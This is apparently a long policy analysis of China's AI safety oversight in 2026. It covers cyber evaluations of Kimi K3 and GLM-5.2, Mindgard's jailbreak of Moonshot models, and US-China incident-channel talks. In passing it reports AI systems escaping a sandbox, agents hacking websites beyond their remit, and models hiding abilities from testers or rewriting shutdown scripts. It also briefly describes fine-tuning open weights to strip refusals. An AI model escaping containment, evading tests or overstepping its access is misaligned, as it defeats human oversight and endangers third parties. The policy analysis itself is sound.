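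CAISI found that GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, might be more resistant to jailbreaks and hijacking than the other Chinese open-weight models it had tested. But GLM-5.2 blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than the American models, and its safeguards did not stop it from helping to develop software exploits, which are programs that use a flaw to attack a system.

### How dangerous is a model without strong safeguards?

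Weak safeguards matter more as a model becomes more capable. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) measured how capable Moonshot's model was in a cyberattack. It used ExploitBench, a set of 41 real flaws in the software that runs web pages in Chrome. It also had the models attack a simulated company network of about 20 computers, a task that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours.

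| Measure | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Leading American models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 24% | 32% | 76.2% on average |
| Flaws used to run the attacker's own code | Not given | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 on average |
| Average step reached in the 32-step network attack | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |
| Network attacks completed | Not given | 1 of 10 | 6 and 7 of 10 for the best two |

The American average on ExploitBench comes from The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. The table shows that Kimi K3 was worse at carrying out attacks than the best American models, but not that it was safer. The testers had switched off the American models' safeguards to measure their full ability, while Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks. An ordinary user could therefore get less help from the American models than these numbers suggest.

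Kimi K3 succeeded only once, but the institutes concluded that it could attack a small, poorly defended company network by itself if someone ordered it to and gave it a way in. The simulation was easier than most real attacks because nobody was defending the network and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. The tests were also preliminary, and the estimate of Kimi K3's overall cyber ability relied on ExploitBench alone.

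How far Chinese models trail American ones depends on what is measured. CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and judged it about eight months behind the leading American models overall, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*. In cyber capability, CAISI placed GLM-5.2 level with Anthropic's Opus 4.6, which had come out four months earlier. A lag of a few months gives defenders some time to fix the flaws that the best American models can find, but large organisations often take longer than that to update their software.

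Foreign tests cannot replace domestic ones. By June 2026 the US government had published only three assessments of Chinese models, each weeks or months after the model's release, according to Remler. One covered Kimi K2 Thinking, which CAISI considered the most capable Chinese model when Moonshot released it in November 2025. Chinese regulators can get access before launch, so they could look for the same weaknesses while the company can still fix them. But CAICT observed in its 2025 report that Chinese evaluations focus on compliance with domestic laws and values, while foreign ones pay more attention to frontier risks.

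### Moonshot's review and its next model

In July 2026 researchers at Mindgard, a British company that tests AI security, jailbroke two Moonshot models, Kimi K2.6 and K3 Swarm. The models then discussed biological weapons and assassinations and suggested harmful ideas of their own, according to Mint's *China's Kimi AI models bypass guardrails on bioweapons, assassinations*. Mindgard added that hackers might be able to use a jailbroken Kimi K2.6 to run code on connected computers and reach the internet.

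Mindgard did not establish whether the models' advice on weapons would work, and a chatbot can describe a biological weapon confidently while getting an essential step wrong. Mindgard also sells security testing, so it benefits from publicity about insecure models. But Moonshot did not reject the findings, and told the BBC in September that it was conducting an internal review and discussing the matter with Mindgard. It also criticised Mindgard for publishing the weakness, according to the Israeli news site Ynet. Mindgard replied that it had informed Moonshot on 27 July and had withheld the important details of its method.

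A model could pass every numerical test in GB/T 45654-2025 and still have this weakness, because the standard calls for companies to monitor for malicious inputs but sets no minimum score for resisting jailbreaks. The case also shows the value of independent testers, since Moonshot announced its review only after outsiders found the problem. Outsiders also reported Kimi K3's escape from a British sandbox.

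Moonshot took a more substantial step in October when it introduced Kimi K3.1 Pro. The company said it had removed cyber-related material from the model's training while keeping its general coding skills, according to ChinaTechNews' *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model* (2026). It planned to publish the weights by 4 November, but said it did not want its open-weight models to advance "the absolute frontier of cyber capability".

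This protects an open-weight model better than a refusal does, because users cannot simply unlock knowledge that the model never acquired. But it is incomplete, since finding a flaw in a program requires many of the same skills as writing one, and anyone who downloads the weights can retrain the model on cyber material. Moonshot may also have had commercial and legal reasons. A week earlier, China had proposed banning the export of AI technology that generates malicious software and restricting tools that look for security flaws.

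Moonshot's promise covers only models that would exceed the best cyber capability in the world. Kimi K3 was far below that level when it completed the simulated network attack, so Moonshot could have released it unchanged without breaking the promise. To find out how much hacking ability Kimi K3.1 Pro has really lost, outside testers would have to give it the same exploits and network that Kimi K3 had.

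## Will Beijing build and enforce stronger oversight?

Beijing will probably write stricter AI rules, and it can introduce them quickly. It is less likely to enforce them against a leading developer whose model is dangerous but politically inoffensive. The government depends on these companies for growth, and there appears to be no public record of it penalizing anyone for a model's dangerous capabilities.

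### The missing AI law

The AI article in the amended Cybersecurity Law has been in force since January 2026, but it mostly commits the state to support research and improve supervision. The amendment also raised fines, and serious offences can lead to suspension, closure or loss of licence, according to People's Daily Online's *China weighs draft amendment to cybersecurity law* (2025). A company faces these penalties only if it breaks a specific duty, and no company is yet required to test models for extreme risks.

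A general AI law could create one. In 2023 and 2024 the State Council planned to send a draft to the legislature, but its 2025 plan mentioned only legislative work for the "healthy development" of AI. Officials promised several times in 2026 to move faster:

- On 27 May, Vice Minister of Justice Wu Zeng said that comprehensive legislative work on AI would speed up, according to People's Daily Online's *China to refine AI-related legal framework* (2026).
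- On 31 July, Jiang Yi, spokesman for the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), promised a faster legislative process for the AI law, as the Hong Kong news service etnet reported.
- In August, the foreign ministry's Sun Xiaobo told a UN meeting that China was accelerating research into broader AI legislation, according to the Bangladeshi newspaper Prothom Alo.
- On 3 November, the NDRC's Wang Ruomeng again promised faster lawmaking.

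The reports of these statements give no date for a draft. Sun's wording suggests that officials were still deciding what the law should contain, though Jiang had spoken a few weeks earlier as if the process was under way. Officials also promised growth alongside the law. At the May press conference, Wu mentioned AI together with drones and air taxis, and Global Times' *China to speed up legislation on development of AI, low-altitude economy* (2026) presented both laws as ways to promote innovation. The NDRC's July briefing paired the AI law with building computing infrastructure more efficiently, according to MLex's *China targets AI infrastructure bottlenecks, pushes AI law under new 5-year plan* (2026).

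Some Chinese lawyers think the delay is sensible. AFD China, an intellectual property firm, argues in Mondaq's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Governance Calls For Effective Legislation* that China should regulate industries one at a time because their risks differ so much. The firm wants China to learn from court cases and local pilots, and pass a national law later. Yan Jun, a judge at the Beijing Internet Court, said seeking perfect rules at an early stage is "unrealistic and potentially stifling", according to People's Daily Online's *Legal tools essential for AI regulation*.

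Regulating AI by industry works well for a medical chatbot or a driverless car, because a health or transport regulator already knows what can go wrong. It works less well for a frontier model, which belongs to no single industry. If a model learned to copy itself inside a developer's laboratory, neither the health ministry nor the transport ministry would have a reason to investigate. A short general law could fill this gap, but it would have to specify who examines such a model and what they can do if it fails.

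### The plan of November 2026

Wang is deputy director of the NDRC's department for innovation and high technology. The rules he announced would cover the whole life of a model, as well as data and computing power. According to Báo Mới's *Trung Quốc dự định ban hành bộ tiêu chuẩn về quản lý*, officials would regularly check how the rules work and change the ones that no longer fit. Companies would get transition periods and detailed guidance. Each industry would have regulatory sandboxes, where companies could test products under relaxed rules and correct mistakes.

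The plan would require developers and operators to disclose safety risks, incidents and vulnerabilities, which could become its most useful part. Outsiders reported both Kimi K3's escape from a British test environment and the jailbreaks of Moonshot's models. The duty would make Moonshot report a similar escape in its own laboratory, which outsiders would otherwise not hear about. But reports of the briefing mention no deadline, penalty for failing to disclose or definition of an incident. Without a definition, a developer could decide that a model that rewrote its shutdown script had a software bug, and report nothing.

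Bloomberg saw the plan as an attempt to find a balance while recognising that AI could escape control or help with cyberattacks, according to the South Korean broadcaster SBS. That may be right, but the NDRC's main job is to promote development, and much of the briefing was about growth. Wang cited more than 56,000 smart factories and said that practical applications would drive further innovation, according to IT之家. He also promised action on deepfakes, job losses and emotional dependence on AI. Many voters in a democracy would recognise these problems, and Beijing has reason to worry about them too.

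Later that month the National Data Administration proposed a rule that would give companies grounds for reducing or avoiding liability for what their AI produces if they had obeyed the law and taken "reasonable and necessary" measures, etnet reported. The rule would reward developers for having good safeguards and keeping records of them. It could also protect careless developers, unless regulators specify which measures are reasonable for a model that can write attack software.

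### Reasons to expect stronger oversight

The Chinese government can impose safeguards without waiting for companies to agree. Sayak Basu makes this point in Mint's *As US giants OpenAI and Anthropic warn about risks*, contrasting China's government-made safeguards with voluntary promises. The contrast holds for labels and political content, but China also relies largely on voluntary promises to address extreme risks.

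Beijing already has a system for examining models before launch, and could extend it. In a New York Times article that The Star reprinted as *Move fast, but obey the rules*, Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment said that Alibaba's legal duties to test a model before launch differ considerably from OpenAI's. Provincial offices could add questions about nerve agents to the ones they already ask about politics. Testing for self-copying would be harder, because it would require a secure laboratory and people who can build realistic traps for the model. Singer also pointed out that California's law requires companies to plan for loss of control, while Chinese rules concentrate on information and data.

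The strongest argument that Beijing will build stronger oversight is how quickly it makes rules. The amended Cybersecurity Law had its first reading in September 2025 and took effect less than four months later. Regulators published draft rules on AI companions in December 2025, and the final rules took effect in July 2026. In December 2026 the industry ministry proposed mandatory ethics standards for humanoid robots, which it said would be the first in the world. According to Head Topics' *China Proposes First Mandatory Ethics Rules for Humanoid Robots*, robots would have to identify themselves as machines and have a one-click switch to turn off their emotional modes.

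Companies take these rules seriously. Samm Sacks of New America, an American policy institute, visited China in the summer of 2026, and many technology companies told her they were worried about the companion rules. She wrote in a Financial Times article, which Al Bayan republished in Arabic, that some had withdrawn their AI agents from app stores.

The draft export controls of October 2026 had an even faster effect. The commerce ministry wants to add 40 technologies to its control list and ban the export of 14 of them outright. It asked companies to register exports before the list was final, an interim requirement for which ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) found no precedent. Ding and Anderson's Bloomberg report, *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban*, found that within weeks Tencent had reduced the cyber functions of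 its Hy4 model before release and Alibaba had launched its new flagship Qwen model without publishing the weights. Moonshot's removal of cyber material from Kimi K3.1 Pro was thus part of a wider change.

It is hard to say how much of this change the draft caused. Z.AI had already reviewed the security of GLM-5.3 and warned organisations about flaws before releasing it in August, two months before the proposal. Alibaba can also earn more from a model that customers cannot download. But three large developers made similar changes soon after the government proposed a ban, which suggests a clear official signal can influence what they release.

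The ministry said it wanted to prevent attacks on critical infrastructure and keep AI under human control, according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026). But Charles Li, an analyst at the cybersecurity research organisation TeamT5, told Ding and Anderson that Beijing increasingly sees its models' cyber capabilities as strategic assets. Either motive would lead to the same export ban, but domestic rules would differ, because a government worried about misuse would restrict a hacking model, while one that wanted an asset would keep it for its own use.

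Sacks makes a different argument, based on the Party's own interests. She accepts that the Party puts political control first, but says that to stay in power it must also respond to public demands, and that new rules often follow an incident. In Wuhan, for instance, taxi drivers' protests against Baidu's driverless cars got the leadership's attention. She also cites a September 2026 report linked to the CAC on the risks of advanced AI. It covers attacks on power and health systems as well as a catastrophic loss of control over superintelligence, and calls for evaluations before deployment.

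Her evidence shows that Chinese officials listen to more than one kind of concern. But public pressure may produce strong rules on jobs and companion apps long before it produces any on loss of control, because nobody outside a laboratory can see a model hide its abilities from testers the way taxi drivers can see the cars that threaten their jobs.

### Growth and competition

The main argument against expecting strong oversight is that the Party needs growth. Singer told the New York Times that the Party wants to make sure "AI rules are not so burdensome that it stalls growth". When Jiang promised in July 2026 to speed up the AI law, he also reported that AI-related industries were growing by more than 30 per cent and that national AI computing capacity was 2.8 times as large as a year earlier. Officials would find it hard to hold back one of the few parts of the economy that are growing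 this quickly.

China weakened its interim measures on generative AI between the draft and the final version. The 2023 draft would have required all training data to comply with censorship rules, which would have set developers back by months because their models learned from foreign sources such as Reddit and Wikipedia. The final version applied content restrictions to what a system produces for the public. Alice Zhu, a lawyer who has represented Alibaba, told the New York Times that some influential technology companies had successfully lobbied for changes to draft policies.

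The final version was arguably a better rule. Training a model on Wikipedia does not make it dangerous, and regulators still controlled what users saw. Lobbying can also correct technical mistakes. But companies could make the same argument against a necessary but expensive safety test, and officials may be unable to tell which objections are valid.

Competition with the United States gives the companies another argument. CNA reported that when American AI leaders called for a slower pace in September 2026, China Daily dismissed the call as a "coordinated play" to preserve American dominance, and Global Times called Anthropic's proposal a "Cold War playbook". A Chinese official who then proposed delaying a domestic model could easily appear to be helping the United States.

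In Mint's *China is moving fast on AI. It's also keeping it in line*, Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment acknowledges that Chinese testing rules delayed some launches and drove some companies away from generative AI, but argues that well-designed regulation has not stopped China from competing. Stanford University's 2026 AI Index counted 35 notable Chinese models in 2025 and 59 American ones, and described the performance gap as effectively closed.

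The reply is convincing about China's current rules, which mostly affect a finished model's answers. A developer can add filters shortly before launch without weakening the model's coding or mathematics. Rules against extreme risks might require months of testing or removing a valuable ability. China's success under content rules weakens the claim that any regulation would mean losing the race, but it does not show that China could stay competitive under stricter safety rules.

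### Who would find the failures?

Testing powerful models requires skills that regulators lack and companies pay well for. In 2024, one lawyer described the CAC as already struggling with registrations, and more complicated tests would add to its workload.

The government can draw on outside experts. Sheehan and Singer noted that universities, laboratories and companies including Alibaba and Huawei contributed to version 2.0 of TC260's framework. The robot makers Unitree, AgiBot and UBTech also helped write the standards for their own products. This is an efficient way to write technical rules but a poor way to check whether companies follow them, because the experts who understand a model best often work for its developer or hope to.

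Anthropic has called for independent monitors inside AI companies for a similar reason. China has not proposed any, and relies on duties for developers, official standards, security assessments and outside testing, according to The Standard. Outside testing can work if testers choose what to test and can publish the results. In China, a tester who embarrassed a national champion would risk angering officials, and a newspaper that wanted to report the result would have to consider censorship.

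Sacks offers some evidence that courts can help. Chinese courts have ruled for people who lost their jobs to AI, and in September 2026 the Supreme People's Court held that makers and sellers of AI systems can be liable for harm to people or property. Academics with government ties have proposed going further by requiring companies to prove they were not responsible. This would help victims considerably, because a patient injured by a medical chatbot cannot inspect its code.

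But Chinese courts answer to the Party. When a senior judge promised new rules on AI cases at a May 2026 press conference, he appeared beside an official from the Party commission that oversees the courts. A judge may well rule against an ordinary company that has injured a customer, yet hesitate when the defendant is one of the country's most important AI developers. Courts also cannot help before a dangerous model has harmed someone.

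Deaths can make regulators act even in a favoured industry. In March 2025 three university students died in a Xiaomi car whose driver was using an assisted-driving mode. Carmakers had expected approval that year for more advanced systems and were preparing to mass-produce cars with them, but regulators slowed the approvals after the crash. The crash was impossible to hide, but an AI model's escape from a test environment would be much easier to keep quiet if it hurt no one, even though it could be a warning of something worse.

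### From leniency to crackdown and back

In *High Wire* (2024), Angela Huyue Zhang, a legal scholar at the University of Southern California, offers an explanation for why Chinese regulation can change so suddenly. She argues that agencies tend to be lenient while the top leadership supports an industry, because nobody wants to be blamed for hurting it. Problems build up, and the leaders may not hear about them. When a crisis gets the leaders' attention, agencies compete to look loyal and punish companies harder than necessary. Investment then falls, and the leaders tell the agencies to ease off.

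The technology crackdown fits most of this account. For years, regulators let internet companies grow with little interference. In November 2020 they halted the stock market listing of Ant Group, Alibaba's financial affiliate, days after its founder Jack Ma had criticised them in public. In April 2021 they fined Alibaba 18.2 billion yuan (about $2.8 billion) for antitrust violations, and in July 2022 they fined the ride-hailing company Didi about 8 billion yuan over its handling of data. By the time of the Didi fine, the economy had weakened, and the leadership had promised in April 2022 to support internet companies again.

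Officials had been preparing data protection laws for years before Ma's speech, and these laws remained in force after the campaign ended, so the campaign was not entirely an overreaction to a crisis. Zhang's account explains the timing and harshness of the penalties better than it explains the legislation.

AI also differs in that regulators were strict about content from the start. The CAC wrote rules for chatbots within months of ChatGPT's release and delayed their public launch. Zhang's account fits extreme risks better, since regulators have left those largely to the companies. By that account, Beijing might do little until a Chinese model caused a disaster, and then restrict the whole industry.

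A sudden crackdown would be a bad way to prevent loss of control. Companies that expected one would have reason to hide their mistakes, and regulators in a hurry would probably restrict what they could easily count, such as apps and accounts. They might also relax the rules as soon as growth slowed. Steady inspections would be easier for developers to plan for.

### Cities that regulate the companies they fund

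Local governments have a conflict of interest, because their provincial internet offices receive the paperwork for new AI services while they use public money to attract AI companies. In Beijing, the city's internet office handles registrations from local companies such as Zhipu (also known as Z.AI), and a city investment fund bought into Zhipu in 2024. State-backed investors in Hangzhou, Zhuhai and Chengdu also put money into Zhipu in March 2025. If Beijing's officials became much stricter than those elsewhere, the company could move some of its work to another city.

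A 2022 Shanghai law to promote the AI industry allows city departments to list minor violations for which companies will receive guidance instead of a fine. In July 2025 the city offered vouchers worth up to 1 billion yuan (about $140 million) for computing power, models and training data. A warning is probably appropriate for a company that forgets a form, but leniency becomes risky if officials also treat a missing safety test as minor.

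Shenzhen, the home of Tencent, adopted an AI law in the same year. It lets companies try out low-risk products before official standards exist but requires an advance assessment for high-risk uses. The city also offers up to 500 million yuan a year in vouchers for training models. Because Shenzhen is not a province, registrations go to the internet office of Guangdong, which has less to lose than the city does if a company moves to Guangzhou, though it would still not want the company to leave the province.

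Of Beijing, Shanghai and Shenzhen, Shanghai has the clearest case of a criminal penalty for AI developers. A court there sentenced two people to prison, one for four years and the other for 18 months, for developing an app that produced obscene material for profit. They appealed. There appears to be no public record of any of the three cities penalising a leading developer over a dangerous capability.

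Local governments do not always protect their companies, because they have to obey the CAC during a campaign. A local official who let a politically offensive chatbot through would risk his career, but he has little to gain from delaying a popular model over a danger that his superiors have not asked about. In guidelines of October 2026, the Party and government threatened to hold officials accountable for major losses from "blind investment", according to The Standard's *China vows to curb tech bubbles, keep AI risks in check* (2026). They also called for risk warnings and emergency response, but the published summary mentions no similar punishment for an official who approves an unsafe model.

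### Penalties so far

The known cases against AI developers concern content, personal data and paperwork. In May 2025, for instance, a notification centre under the police ministry named Moonshot's Kimi and Zhipu's chatbot among 35 apps that had collected personal data improperly.

| Problem | Developer | Known official response | Dangerous capability? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obscene content | Two developers of an app in Shanghai | Prison sentences, under appeal | No |
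| Excessive collection of personal data | Moonshot and Zhipu | Public naming | No |
| Missing registration, poor review or missing labels | Services in the 2026 campaign | Action against 14,000 products | No sign of it |
| Advice on weapons and assassinations | Moonshot | None announced | Yes |

The jailbreak of Moonshot's models is the closest thing so far to a test of enforcement. Regulators may have questioned the company privately, since Chinese officials often summon companies without announcing it. A private warning could make Moonshot fix its models, but other developers would not learn what the authorities expect.

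When Zhipu prepared to list its shares in Hong Kong, it warned investors about the cost of compliance. It said regulators might not always find it compliant, and that a finding against it could have serious legal and financial consequences. The rules it described included a duty to stop information that the government considers illegal. So investors already regard Chinese AI enforcement as a real risk, and regulators could use that fear to improve safety if they penalized dangerous capabilities.

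### Signs of real strengthening

A binding capability threshold would be the clearest sign of stronger oversight. It would depend on what a model can do, such as whether it can break into a defended network without help, and would apply before anyone used the model outside the laboratory. The draft export controls come close, because they would restrict models by size and world ranking. But size and ranking are only rough guides to danger, and a Chinese company could still sell a restricted model at home without passing any additional safety test.

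The second sign would be a government power to stop a release or a training run. The CAC can already delay a public chatbot by withholding its registration, but its known tests do not cover extreme risks. A new rule would need to specify which results justify a halt, who can order one and how the developer can appeal. The first use of this power against a large company would be more informative than the rule itself, particularly if an American rival was about to release a similar model.

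Regulators could also publish test results with the names of the models, using the industry ministry's planned benchmark and the mandatory standard on agents. Foreign researchers could not check the scores if the results were anonymous, as most were in CAICT's 2025 tests. Publication would embarrass Beijing somewhat, but it would need no new law, and officials could begin with models already on sale.

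## What lies beyond the reach of oversight inside China?

Even if Beijing set a capability threshold and gave regulators the power to halt releases, both would apply only to developers within its reach. Chinese regulators cannot recall model copies that people abroad have downloaded, and they cannot test the unreleased American models they fear. They may also hesitate to be strict while American developers press ahead. Beijing and Washington have begun to talk about these problems, but neither has published a commitment that the other could check.

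### Models that nobody can recall

Suppose Chinese regulators discovered that an open-weight model, released a month earlier, could guide a beginner through an attack on a water company. They could order the developer and Chinese hosting sites to take the files down, but people in other countries would already have copies, and nobody keeps a complete list of those people. The developer could not switch the copies off, because they run without any connection to it. The developer could publish a corrected version, but a criminal would have no reason to install it.

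The developer of a closed model, which users reach only through the company's servers, can correct it for everyone at once. With an open-weight model, users can even remove the safeguards by retraining it on examples of harmful requests followed by helpful answers until it stops refusing. This takes far less computing power than the original training, because the model already has the knowledge and only its tendency to refuse has to change. A Chinese order to restore the safeguards would not bind a user in Brazil.

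The largest models need many expensive chips, so most people use them through hosting companies, which the Brazilian government could require to block dangerous requests. A criminal group with its own machines would escape that rule too. Beijing can do the most before a model is released, by testing it, having dangerous material removed from its training data or keeping the weights private. The export controls it drafted in October 2026 could stop later releases but not recall earlier ones.

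Open weights also have safety benefits. Anyone can inspect the model, so the American institute CAISI could look for weaknesses in DeepSeek's models on its own computers. Defenders can also use the models, as Hugging Face did with Z.AI's GLM-5.2 after OpenAI's agents broke into its systems in July 2026. The victim of a break-in has to study attack code and computer records that may contain passwords. If it runs an open-weight model on its own computers, the records stay in-house and no outside provider's filter can block the attack code.

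Attackers benefit from the same freedom. Defenders gain more from it if they find and fix flaws before anyone exploits them, but many organisations are too slow to do this. The case for releasing weights therefore weakens as models get better at hacking.

### American models that Chinese regulators cannot test

State security minister Chen Yixin fears that American models could endanger China's critical infrastructure, but his government does not control those models. China can block a foreign chatbot at home, but a hacker in a third country could still use it against a Chinese hospital. Chinese testers with a foreign account could test the public version, but they would have no access to an unreleased model, which might be more capable and have fewer safeguards.

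OpenAI has acknowledged that its agents hacked into websites, including an Australian government data portal, according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*. Australia is an American ally, yet its regulators presumably had no chance to examine the agents beforehand. Chinese regulators could expect even less cooperation. They can make Chinese network operators improve their defences, but control of the agents rests with American companies and the American government.

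The US government has the opposite fear. On 20 November 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks was for American laboratories to keep their lead, The Straits Times reported. If both governments see their own progress as protection against the other's models, each has a reason to speed up.

### The race argument

A simple game shows why careful governments might still race. Each government can either hold its developers back until their models pass demanding safety tests or let them go as fast as they can. The numbers rank the results for each country from 1 (worst) to 4 (best).

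| | United States is careful | United States races |
|---|---|---|
| **China is careful** | China 3, United States 3 | China 1, United States 4 |
| **China races** | China 4, United States 1 | China 2, United States 2 |

The Beijing Daily reporter Jin Liang saw a prisoner's dilemma in military AI. China does better by racing whatever the United States does. If the United States is careful, racing gives China the lead (a payoff of 4 rather than 3), and if the United States races, racing keeps China from falling behind (2 rather than 1). The United States faces the same choice, so both race and get 2, although both would have got 3 by being careful.

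President Donald Trump's remarks are consistent with the table. After his September summit with Xi Jinping, he said the United States would not be "putting on brakes" and added, "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. In WFTV's *China's nuclear buildup is 'hot and heavy,' Trump says*, Ilaria Mazzocco of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, sees little incentive for either country to restrict itself if it does not believe the other will do the same.

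But the table assumes that a country gains most by racing alone, which is doubtful if careless development could produce a model that its own makers cannot control. If this danger lowered the value of racing alone from 4 to 2, China would do better by being careful whenever the United States was careful too (3 instead of 2). It would race only if it expected the United States to race. Each country would still have to trust the other, but neither would gain by cheating. Whether the two governments see an advantage in racing alone could therefore depend on how seriously they take loss of control.

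The table also describes a single decision, while the two countries will face the same choice with every new generation of models. Suppose each is careful until the other cheats, and then races in every round after that. With the original numbers, cheating gains a country one point immediately and loses it one point in every later round. If each round matters only a fraction *d* as much as the one before, the losses add up to *d* + *d*² + *d*³ + … = *d*/(1 − *d*). They outweigh the gain if *d* is greater than one half, so a government that cares enough about the future would keep its word. This strategy only works if each country can tell when the other has cheated.

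Companies may race even when their governments would prefer caution. Some safeguards, such as keeping AI agents off the public internet during testing, barely slow a developer down, so China could require them whatever the United States did.

### Has the AI dialogue met?

American and Chinese officials held a first government dialogue on AI in Geneva in May 2024. Two years later, Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing to restart the dialogue, according to *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a collection of essays from Tsinghua University. Tsinghua's security centre and the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, have also held 14 rounds of unofficial talks since 2019.

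On 24 September 2026, China's commerce ministry announced that China and the United States had held the first meeting of their new official AI dialogue under the trade negotiations, during a round of talks in the United States (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). Vice Premier He Lifeng and Bessent led it, 聯合新聞網 reported.

At the Washington summit that week, Trump and Xi made the dialogue more formal. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) reports that the White House described the dialogue's purpose as "to exchange views on risks and benefits", and that the next exchange is due by November. The Chinese account in Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) is nearly the same. Both governments also announced a communication channel for AI incidents.

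Bessent described his plans for the talks on 10 November. He expected the two countries to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Gilad Abiri argued in the Chinese news site Caixin that the next topic should be what developers must do before they release a system. That would be a bigger step, because a country can share its testing methods without requiring any company to use them.

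The two sides set the next round for 27 November, according to 聯合新聞網. There appears to be no public account of what they discussed, or confirmation that the meeting took place.

### Does the incident channel work?

There is no public evidence that the channel is operating. In his November speech, Bessent still described the two countries as establishing it, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), a report by the Russian state outlet Sputnik. Neither government appears to have announced since then that the channel is open or has been used.

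The two governments have not publicly settled what the incident channel is for. Before the summit, the United States proposed an alert system for AI incidents that threaten national security, but *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) notes that the White House fact sheet did not define an incident. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that it was also unclear what each side would have to tell the other.

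Such a channel could be valuable if, for example, an American AI agent escaped from a test and entered the network of a Chinese power company. Chinese engineers would see an intruder coming from the United States, but they might not know whether an intelligence agency had sent it. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted in The Straits Times, warns that it is unclear how either government would assure the other that such an intrusion was not a deliberate attack.

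A phone call alone might not be enough, because a government that had ordered an attack could also call it an accident. The American official would need to give details that the Chinese engineers could check, such as the addresses the agent was using and when the developer would shut it down. If the intrusion then stopped on time, the explanation would be more believable but still not proven, since an intelligence agency can also stop an attack on schedule.

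*中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, from 玉渊谭天, a commentary account linked to China's state broadcaster, calls for a more demanding version of the channel. The two countries would agree on which incidents they must report, how quickly, what information they must share and what happens if one of them fails to report. They would also agree on common definitions of a "major risk" and a serious loss of control. A person involved in the Chinese negotiations told the account that time had been very short in September and that the two sides planned to take up specific questions in November.

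### What Shenzhen added

The presidents' meeting in Shenzhen on 19 November produced little that outsiders can examine. Apart from the unwritten understanding on military decisions, the Chinese government reported a promise to cooperate more on AI. It also announced an action plan for the whole relationship, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. Neither government published a definition of an AI incident or a start date for the channel.

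The two countries were also in a dispute over chips. Three days before the meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened controls on American AI chips, including those that Chinese companies rent in overseas data centres. China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures. Trump may also find it harder to keep his promises because the Democrats won both chambers of Congress on 3 November. Guo Shan of the consultancy Hutong Research said the result had reduced Trump's room to act, according to CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce*.

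### The United Nations and the World AI Cooperation Organization

Beijing wants more than a two-country arrangement. In September the foreign ministry's spokesman, Guo Jiakun, said that no single country or company could solve the problem and that the United Nations should play the main role, according to ETV Bharat. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang also called for a World AI Cooperation Organization, provisionally based in Shanghai. Beijing presents it as a way to coordinate rules and help developing countries benefit from AI, but Li did not propose giving it inspectors.

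People can run copies of open-weight models anywhere, which is a good reason to involve more countries. Beijing probably also expects a friendlier audience at the UN, where most members are developing countries and many have reason to welcome cheap Chinese models.

Washington rejects a strong global body. Stan reports that Michael Kratsios, director of the White House's science and technology office, wrote that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". China's support for UN action also has limits, since it did not vote for the 2025 resolution on AI and nuclear weapons.

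### Beijing's answer to calls for a slowdown

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, called for more caution in September and again on 30 November 2026. Chinese officials share some of their fears but favour a different remedy. Guo responded to the September warnings by calling for global rules and stronger safeguards against AI "getting out of control", but did not endorse a slower pace.

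One reason is suspicion of American motives. Chinese state newspapers saw the September calls as an attempt to preserve American dominance, while Trump claimed that restrictions on AI would benefit China. Who would benefit depends on the terms. If both countries stopped at the same time, the United States would probably keep its lead, but if only American companies stopped, Chinese companies could catch up.

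Chinese experts gave further reasons against slowing AI at a forum in Hong Kong after the November essays, according to DonanımHaber's *Çinli uzmanlar, OpenAI ve Anthropic'in yapay zekâyı yavaşlatma çağrısına karşı çıktı*, a Turkish report. Gao Wen, who directs Peng Cheng Laboratory and advises the government on AI, said development mattered most. He would restrict only systems that could exceed the limits of their design or change their own goals. Gong Ke, who heads a Chinese institute for AI strategy, said scientific evidence and market conditions should determine the pace, not appeals from powerful people with their own interests. He recommended safety standards and compulsory incident reports, as in civil aviation.

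These proposals could be stricter than they sound. Aviation regulators certify an aircraft before it carries passengers and can ground every aircraft of the same type after a crash. Similar powers over AI would let regulators hold back a particular model, but would not work on open-weight copies abroad. Gao's rule would depend on identifying in advance which models could change their goals, but TC260 has warned that models may hide their abilities during tests.

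The disagreement is therefore more about pace than about whether the danger exists. Xue Lan of Tsinghua University, who moderated the forum, said that AI had already begun to improve itself.

### Verification, deadlines and penalties

The two governments have published only one deadline, which is to hold another round of talks by November. They have published no time limit for reporting an incident, no way to check a report and no penalty for failing to report one. Unpublished terms may exist, but other countries and independent researchers cannot rely on them.

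In the Tsinghua collection, Sun Chenghao attributes the slow progress on military AI to verification problems and a lack of trust, and recommends more cooperation in less sensitive areas. Open-weight models would be a practical place to start, because American and Chinese institutes could run the same safety tests on the same downloaded files and compare results without revealing secrets. However, these tests would not cover models that developers in either country had not released.

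Penalties would be harder to agree on, because no court could impose them on either government. If one country hid an incident, the other could suspend the talks or restrict trade, but suspending the talks would also cut off a source of warnings. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told reporters before the Shenzhen meeting that an arms control treaty for AI was "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future".

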